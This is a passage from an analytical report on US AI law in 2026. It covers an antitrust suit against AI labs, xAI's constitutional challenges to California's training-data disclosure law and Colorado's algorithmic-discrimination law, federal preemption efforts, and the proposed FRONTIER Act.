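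The complaint also alleges that talks began months earlier. It cites a July statement in which senior staff at several labs said that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The statement helps to show a motive for an agreement, but its signatories also called on governments to act, which suggests that they weren't relying on a private deal.

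The companies had not publicly answered the allegations by 19 September, and no ruling has been reported. The claims, brought on behalf of a proposed class, remain unproven.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman was right about work that each company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, but Amodei's caution was the better legal judgement for a joint limit on training or releases.

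A waiver from the administration might not be enough either, because private plaintiffs can still sue even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Reliable immunity would normally have to come from Congress. Under the White House Accord, competitors will meet regularly to develop standards, and Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. Discussing how to test a model should be fairly safe, but discussing when to release one would be much riskier.

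In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that even sharing safety research directly between companies could violate antitrust law, and argues that a government agency or a private governance body should handle it. He also proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. A developer that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Withdrawing would then put this protection at risk, as well as the developer's reputation. The protection would also leave victims of misuse dependent on how well the private body had checked the developer.

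The plaintiffs say they do not object to one company slowing down for safety reasons, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors who would benefit from the result. Developers that think a slowdown is necessary can therefore lobby together for a law requiring one, at much less legal risk than by agreeing to one among themselves.

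## Lawsuits: xAI against California and Colorado

A company that lobbies only has to persuade a legislator that a rule is unwise. In court, it has to show that the rule is unlawful. Elon Musk's xAI has tried this against two broad state laws on AI. On 29 December 2025 it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over SB 24-205, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. (The company has since become SpaceXAI, but the court papers use the old name.)

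### What a developer must show before trial

A constitutional case can last for years, and a company that has to publish its secrets in the meantime gains little by winning at the end, so xAI asked for a preliminary injunction against AB 2013. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists what the company had to show:

- that it was likely to win the case;
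- that it faced irreparable harm without an injunction;
- that this harm outweighed the harm to the state from suspending the law;
- that an injunction was in the public interest.

In a free speech case, the likelihood of winning usually decides whether a judge grants a preliminary injunction, because courts treat even a brief loss of constitutional rights as irreparable. The judge has to estimate that likelihood from the complaint, briefs and written statements, usually before either side has obtained the other's documents. Denying an injunction therefore doesn't mean that the law is constitutional, as Loring (2026) pointed out after xAI lost its motion.

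A company must also have standing, which here meant facing a credible threat that California would enforce the law against it. California argued that xAI lacked standing, but the judge sided with xAI on this point alone. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge found standing because xAI had published only a limited disclosure, plainly didn't want to publish more, and couldn't get the state to rule out enforcement.

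### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train them, including for systems released as far back as 2022. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member behind the bill, said consumers could use the information to compare competing systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

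The summary must cover twelve topics. These include the data's sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when the developer collected it and first used it. The summary must also describe the number and types of data points and say whether they include personal information or copyrighted material. The developer must describe any cleaning of the data, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and disclose any use of synthetic data (data that software generated). The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence.

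AB 2013 doesn't say how detailed the summary must be. A developer might write only that it used public websites, licensed news archives and text from its own earlier models, amounting to tens of trillions of tokens, or it might list every source and the amount taken from each. A competitor would learn little from the general description but a lot from the full list, so most of xAI's case depends on whether California can demand the list.

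OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries of their training data and did not sue. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary as particularly general. It also notes that the law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's unfair competition statute.

On 30 December, the day after it sued, xAI published what it called a limited disclosure that revealed no trade secrets. Its motion cites the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* for this disclosure. The title suggests the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, which is an unexpected place for a training-data summary.

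### Compelled speech under three tests

xAI's broadest claim is that AB 2013 compels speech, and the First Amendment can protect silence even about plain facts. xAI relied on *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. It also cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case another of Musk's companies won a ruling against a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. The ruling came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

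The *X Corp.* law required companies to disclose how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Those definitions are matters of opinion, unlike the size of a dataset. This difference affects how strictly a court examines a law. Courts use three main tests.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | AB 2013 under this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels or restricts noncommercial speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Would probably fail |
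| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law regulates commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| Deferential test, from *Zauderer* (1985) | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information about a company's goods or services | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden | Would probably pass if a general summary is enough |

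Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it couldn't help consumers another way, such as by requiring performance tests for each model. It would also struggle to explain why the law covers old models that few people still use. Informing consumers may not count as a compelling interest.

The outcome under intermediate scrutiny is harder to predict. xAI argued that consumers care about what a model can do, which it already describes in published "model cards", and that only competitors would benefit from details about the data. Performance tests are more useful to most people, but they cover only the tasks their designers thought to include. A hospital might reasonably want to know whether a model's training included recent medical research. The dates when a developer first used each dataset seem much less useful, so some of the twelve topics are easier to justify than others.

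The deferential test suits most of AB 2013, because details such as the number of data points or the date of collection are facts. The test is harder to apply to copyright. Whether a dataset contains protected material is also a fact, but publishers and authors are suing AI companies over that question, and courts haven't settled how much dispute makes a fact "controversial". The burden of disclosure is light if a page of general description is enough, but it would be heavy if California demanded a full inventory.

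Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public. Under *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug prices, such a requirement generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial, so Bernal first had to decide whether this speech was commercial.

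Bernal considered a dataset summary commercial because it tells people about a product they might use or buy, even though it isn't an advertisement and doesn't offer anything for sale. He rejected xAI's argument that California wanted to influence the output of the company's models. xAI had cited a passage about biased data in the bill's legislative analysis, but Bernal found that it came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute lets the state censor a model because of its data.

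Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny. He said he might be inclined to find that AB 2013 met the deferential standard, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that standard outside cases about misleading advertising. Applying the intermediate test, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left open whether the law goes further than necessary. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough for an injunction because xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

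The order is therefore less favourable to California than the result suggests. xAI could still win under the test Bernal chose if it proves at trial that the summaries help rivals and hardly anyone else.

### Trade secrets

xAI also claimed that AB 2013 takes its property. Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. xAI described confidentiality agreements, restricted access and security drills that protect its dataset information.

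The company made this claim in two forms. In a *per se* taking, the government appropriates a basic part of ownership and must pay, whatever its reasons. xAI argued that the right to exclude others is the basic part of owning a secret, and that publication destroys this right. In a regulatory taking, a court weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI said the loss would be severe and that the law would mainly transfer value from one private company to its competitors. It cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have revealed the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

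The argument about expectations is stronger for some models than for others. xAI began developing its models in early 2023, legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and Newsom signed it that September.

| Model | Release | Stage of AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |
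| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |

In *Monsanto*, the company had a good claim for data it gave the government while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted without that promise. By the same reasoning, xAI could hardly have expected to keep everything about Grok-4's new training data secret, although some of the data may date from 2023.

Bernal didn't need to go that far. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to identify its secrets specifically enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field, and he found that xAI had written about the AI industry in generalities and hypotheticals. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and said the differences were valuable, but it didn't claim that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

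xAI can meet this requirement without showing its trade secrets to competitors, because courts regularly let companies describe them to the judge under seal. It would then have to explain why it can't write a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Sokhansanj observes that if California accepts those summaries, the claim that compliance necessarily reveals secrets becomes much weaker.

### Vague terms

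A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and that a company can't know whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The list of twelve topics is also open-ended. One part of the law refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could include far more.

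Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. He thought a list of topics gave enough guidance even though it wasn't exhaustive. He found the point about the difference between training and development stronger, but he wanted more evidence about how the industry uses those words and what legislators intended.

xAI's claims pull against each other here. The less AB 2013 demands, the harder it is to show that the law takes any secrets, and xAI can't be sure that the law demands them if it also can't tell what the law means. California's position had a similar tension. It told the court that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), yet it would not promise to leave xAI alone. Guidance from the attorney general saying that a general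 summary is enough would remove much of the uncertainty, and probably much of the lawsuit.

### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In May it told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the law advanced an important interest in transparency (Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

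Several groups filed briefs on California's side. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speech against governments, argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The institute told the court that AB 2013 meets this standard because the law informs users and doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Constitution protects commercial speech partly because consumers benefit from the information, so it would be odd to use that protection mainly to withhold information from them.

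A relaxed standard is also risky, because a state hostile to a company could require it to disclose a series of accurate but politically loaded facts, and courts would have little reason to intervene. The requirement that the facts be uncontroversial is meant to prevent this, so the meaning of "uncontroversial" is very important.

The Center for Investigative Reporting told the court that disclosure laws help reporters do their work. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* acknowledges that the center has a direct interest, because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its journalism without permission. CAIDP connected disclosure to catastrophic risk. It argued that removing certain material from training data is probably the best protection against models that help people make weapons, and that outsiders can't check whether developers have removed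 it without information about the data. AB 2013 requires developers to address data cleaning, but they could do so in a sentence that never mentions weapons, so the law would give safety researchers a starting point at most.

A three-judge panel heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Their scepticism is a useful but uncertain sign of how they will rule, because judges sometimes press hardest on the side they end up supporting. No decision has appeared since.

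### Which rulings would endanger SB 53

SB 53 also works mainly by requiring companies to publish information, so xAI's appeal could affect it even though xAI isn't challenging it. The risk to SB 53 depends on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Danger to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| California wins under the deferential test | Stays in force | Lowest |
| California wins under intermediate scrutiny | Stays in force | Low for factual disclosures; unsettled for risk assessments |
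| xAI wins because dataset summaries don't help consumers enough | Suspended, at least for xAI | Limited, since SB 53 has a different purpose |
| xAI wins because the summaries aren't commercial speech | Suspended, at least for xAI | High |
| xAI wins on trade secrets | Suspended, at least for xAI | Limited, since SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets |
| xAI wins on vagueness | Suspended, perhaps for everyone | Limited, since the problem is AB 2013's wording |

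If facts about a product's ingredients aren't commercial speech, a company's plans for preventing a catastrophe almost certainly aren't either, and a court would have to apply strict scrutiny to both. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry such a ruling could also threaten New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in either state, though lawyers there would certainly cite them. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

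A different case may be a greater threat. On 9 November, nine days before the argument in xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, treating those figures as factual commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. The other law, SB 261, would have required companies to report on their financial risks from climate change. The court considered those reports predictive, subjective and potentially ideological, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), so it applied strict scrutiny and found the law probably unconstitutional.

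The disclosures that AB 2013 requires look much more like the emissions figures. The basic facts about a model that SB 53 requires also resemble those figures, and the safety framework mostly describes what the company does. But SB 53 also requires a published assessment of catastrophic risks, which is a prediction about a disputed subject. xAI or another company could argue that courts should treat that requirement the same way as SB 261. California could therefore win against xAI and still be vulnerable to a challenge over the disclosures that matter most for safety.

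California would have good answers. A developer's risk assessment concerns its own product, whereas SB 261 required companies to report how a changing climate would affect their business. SB 53 also aims to prevent mass casualties, which is a stronger purpose than informing shoppers and about as compelling as a state interest can be, so the law might survive even strict scrutiny.

California would have difficulty showing that nothing less restrictive works. A judge might ask why a company has to publish its assessment when it could send it confidentially to the state. California could reply that outside researchers find mistakes that a small agency would miss, but it would need evidence. SB 53's confidential reports on models that companies use internally are less open to this objection, because they go to the Office of Emergency Services and not to the public. If courts ruled against requiring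 companies to publish risk assessments, legislators could keep much of the oversight by requiring confidential filings instead, but the public would lose the ability to scrutinize them.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit has some effect. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another group supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". But AB 2013 has stayed in force, and xAI's larger competitors have complied.

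### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. The law required developers and the companies that deployed these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, which included both deliberate unequal treatment and unequal effects on groups such as women or older people.

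Developers also had to disclose how they trained a system and what discrimination risks its intended uses might create. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. A chatbot that only answered questions generally fell outside the high-risk category if its terms of use prohibited discriminatory content. The law would therefore have affected xAI mainly where customers used Grok to make decisions about people.

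xAI's complaint made four claims, which Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarise:

- **First Amendment.** The law compels speech, discriminates by content and viewpoint, and burdens users' speech.
- **Commerce Clause.** The law regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens trade between states.
- **Vagueness.** Its key provisions are too unclear.
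- **Equal protection.** The law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment.

The speech claim was strongest against the required disclosures and weakest against the duty of care, because a state can regulate conduct, such as a bank's rejection of a loan application, even when that conduct also involves speech. An obstacle to the claim about trade between states was *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farms in other states.

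On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, four months after President Trump ordered it to set up a task force against state AI laws. The department made two arguments, both based on equal protection. The first was that liability for unequal effects forces companies to discriminate, because they would have to adjust their models by race or sex to even out the results. The second was that the law permits intentional discrimination, because it exempts systems that companies use only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

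Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. A developer could close the gap by adding points to women's scores, the kind of adjustment the department feared. Or it might find that the tool penalises career breaks, which are a poor guide to ability and more common among mothers. Removing that penalty would narrow the gap without treating anyone differently because of sex. The law therefore gave companies a reason to look for gaps without necessarily forcing them to discriminate. Federal employment law has prohibited some unjustified unequal effects for decades, so the department's first argument, taken to its limit, would cast doubt on federal statutes too.

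A more specific objection was that Colorado's exemption singled out one purpose for favourable treatment. Since 2023, the Supreme Court has been very sceptical of racial preferences intended to increase diversity. But advertising a job more widely isn't the same as preferring some applicants, and a company that qualified for the exemption would still have had to obey federal civil rights law.

No judge ruled on any of this. Shortly after the department stepped in, xAI agreed not to ask for an injunction until Weiser had finished writing regulations. In return, Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided that request. In a few weeks, the company got a protection that California had refused to offer. Colorado gave up little, since the law was not due to take effect until 30 June.

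### The replacement law

On 14 May 2026, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaced SB 24-205. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and drops the general duty to prevent discrimination.

| | SB 24-205 | Replacement law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty |
| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | No such duty |
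| Technical information for companies that deploy a system | Developers | Developers |
| Notice that a system is involved in an important decision | Deployers | Deployers |
| Explanation, correction of errors and human review after an unfavourable decision | Deployers | Deployers |
| Start | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

An applicant rejected by a hiring tool still gets a notice and an explanation, but nobody is required any longer to check the tool for bias before it rejects anyone. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. However, the applicant or an enforcement agency would have to discover a pattern of bias afterwards, and one person's explanation won't usually reveal it.

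Most of the pressure that brought down Colorado's SB 24-205 predated xAI's lawsuit. Polis signed the law in 2024 with stated reservations and asked legislators to improve it. He and Weiser, who later had to defend the law against xAI, warned that different rules in each state would make it hard to build a strong technology sector. Legislators tried to amend it in 2025, failed to agree, and postponed the law from February to June 2026. In March 2026, before xAI sued, a working group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement built around notices and explanations.

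The legislative calendar also explains the date. Colorado's regular legislative session ends in May, so legislators who wanted to act before 30 June had little time left, even without a lawsuit.

The lawsuit probably made legislators more likely to agree on a replacement, but it probably had little effect on what the replacement contained. Legislators had failed to agree before, and the prospect of defending the old law against both xAI and the federal government gave its supporters a reason to accept a weaker one. The replacement removed the duty of care, which the Justice Department had attacked, but kept required disclosures and notices, which xAI's speech claim could also cover. That fits the working group's plan better than a concession to xAI.

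xAI also lost a possible precedent when the law was replaced. Courts normally won't decide whether a repealed law was constitutional, so other developers have no ruling from this case to use against similar laws elsewhere.

### Other lawsuits by developers

Neither AB 2013 nor SB 24-205 is about catastrophic risk. Neither is a third law that xAI has challenged, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people). A federal court refused to block that law on 31 July 2026, the day before it took effect, and again on 4 September, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The threat Transformer described to SB 53 and similar laws came from a precedent about training data, not from a direct challenge to those laws.

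Developers have less reason to sue over SB 53, since it largely matches what the biggest companies already did. A company that sued to avoid publishing its safety plans would also draw more attention to them. If California adopts the shutdown orders and licensed verifiers that its agencies proposed in November, developers will face heavier duties and a lawsuit will be more likely.

Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense in March 2026 to defend its own limits on the use of Claude. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against it for protected speech. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend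 a related designation while it reviewed the case.

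## The campaign to replace state rules with one federal rule

An act of Congress can displace AI laws in all fifty states at once, while a successful lawsuit removes only one state's law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Technology companies and their allies have sought such a statute for AI since spring 2025.

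### A patchwork, or no rule at all

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131 of them, according to *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the trade association CCIA. CCIA argues that a developer might have to build separate versions of a product for California and New York, or leave one of the two states if their demands were incompatible. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative advocacy group, contends that even reasonable laws become impossible to follow when there are fifty versions of them. It wants Congress to act as it did in 1998, when the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states from taxing internet access.

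Supporters of a single rule also object that a few large states could set policy for the whole country, an argument in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*. This is a serious democratic objection, because a Texan whose AI tools follow California's rules can't vote for California's legislators.

Opponents reply that Congress has no rule to replace the state laws. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told S&P Global (2025) that her organisation also wanted a unified standard but that "only Congress can actually enact one". The National Conference of State Legislatures called preemption an attack on bipartisan work already under way. Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), adds in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that nobody has shown that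 AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws.

States can also act sooner than the federal government. Anthropic made this point when it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

State laws on frontier models conflict less than one might expect from the number of bills, because the three existing laws overlap heavily. The conflict would grow if California and Massachusetts both required outside evaluators to inspect the models themselves.

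The argument that no federal rule exists is strong against a law that would only block state rules, but much weaker against one that would replace state duties with federal duties at least as strict. Whether to override state rules therefore depends on what Congress would put in their place.

### How CCIA reached $600 billion

CCIA claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. It published the figure in November 2025, while members of Congress were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. According to CFO Dive, the association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. These companies would benefit from preemption, so there is reason to check the figure, which has two parts.

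The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. Its own research found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and it assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

This works only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and that number rises by a fifth, only eight more start, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the whole saving on to the government.

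The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the extra output each year. But CCIA's table credits the entire economic gain from AI to preemption, because it presents the higher GDP as the result of preemption and the lower GDP as what happens without it. This would mean that American businesses gain nothing from AI for ten years unless Congress preempts state rules.

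In its own text, CCIA makes the weaker claim that adoption would "likely slow significantly". The extra revenue would be about $56 billion if state laws held back a tenth of the gain, and under $6 billion if they held back a hundredth. CCIA gives no evidence for any particular share.

The same economist, Trevor Wagener, had produced a much lower figure six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

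| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |
| Basis of the tax figure | AI adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth | AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035 |

The total more than doubled because Wagener used a different forecast of AI's effect on the economy. Neither version measures what state laws cost or accounts for any harm they prevent. Complying with fifty sets of rules surely costs something, and the cost could be large for a small company selling hiring or medical software nationwide. CCIA's figure is also no use for judging a narrow federal law on catastrophic risk, which would affect only a few developers.

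### From a moratorium to a policy statement

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but each of its provisions must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied his version of the ban to federal broadband grants, and made the link more explicit after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns. Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the ban, argued that the ban still applied to all state and local AI regulation. It also argued that the revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at stake, not only the $500 million that the bill added.

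The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The count overstates the opposition, because a compromise between Blackburn and Cruz had just collapsed and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was certain to fail. By September he was saying the idea was "not at all dead". Its supporters tried again in the defence bill that winter but failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

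President Trump then acted through the executive branch. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department relied on equal protection, not on the order. The threat to funding is also limited, because the administration can impose only the grant conditions that Congress has authorised. A state that needs the money may still decide not to challenge the conditions in court.

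The White House can also influence state legislators without any legal power over them. In February 2026 its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate, calling HB 286 "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate.

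On 20 March the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, protections for children, zoning powers and rules for their own use of AI. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the White House also opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. The framework therefore offered little to replace the state laws on frontier models. Blackburn, who had led the vote against the 2025 moratorium, proposed her own bill combining preemption with protections for children and creators. She evidently objected to the moratorium's terms more than to preemption itself.

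The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement about state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

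The commission's wording describes an existing doctrine, under which a state law gives way if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress intended. But courts decide whether there is a conflict, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court gave no weight to a federal agency's bare assertion that its rules displaced state law. A policy statement would mostly give companies an argument to cite in court. Colorado's law was also an odd example, since the state had replaced it seven weeks earlier.

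| Attempt | What it could legally do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing AI laws, directly or as a condition of funding | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Start lawsuits and withhold some grants | In force; no court has struck down a state AI law because of it |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Nothing by itself; it asks Congress to act | Congress has not enacted it |
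| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | State the agency's view, which courts need not accept | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displace state duties on three subjects | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much broader text. Their 269-page discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to its preemption of state law. The Democrats who lead a House commission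 on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge many kinds of state measures in court.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July. It would require large developers to have frameworks and yearly audits. Very large developers would also have to undergo continuing assessment by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

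The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. Under the US House of Representatives text, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI, protect children, and enforce general laws. The June draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, the training data law xAI is challenging, but this one probably would not, because AB 2013 was not written to address catastrophic risk.

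The clause goes further in another respect because it has no expiry date. The word "new" is ambiguous and could protect laws that states had already passed, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

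Illinois's SB 315 would require a yearly audit of a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year, even if it had spent only $800 million on AI development in the past three years. That developer would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's audit duty, which begins at $1 billion in spending.

| What Illinois requires | FRONTIER Act as introduced | With floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of the company above | Void, and no federal audit replaces it | Survives |
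| Yearly audit of a company that has spent $2 billion | Void, but a federal audit applies | Survives if it is more protective than the federal one |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, if the federal deadline were 15 days, as in the June draft | Void; the company has 15 days | Survives |
| Compliance with ordinary fraud and negligence law | Survives | Survives |

The second row would cause the most trouble. Illinois might require more of auditors on one point and the federal rules more on another, and someone would have to decide which law protects people better. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. The second method would preserve more state duties but could leave companies with a mix of federal and state requirements that no legislature had designed.

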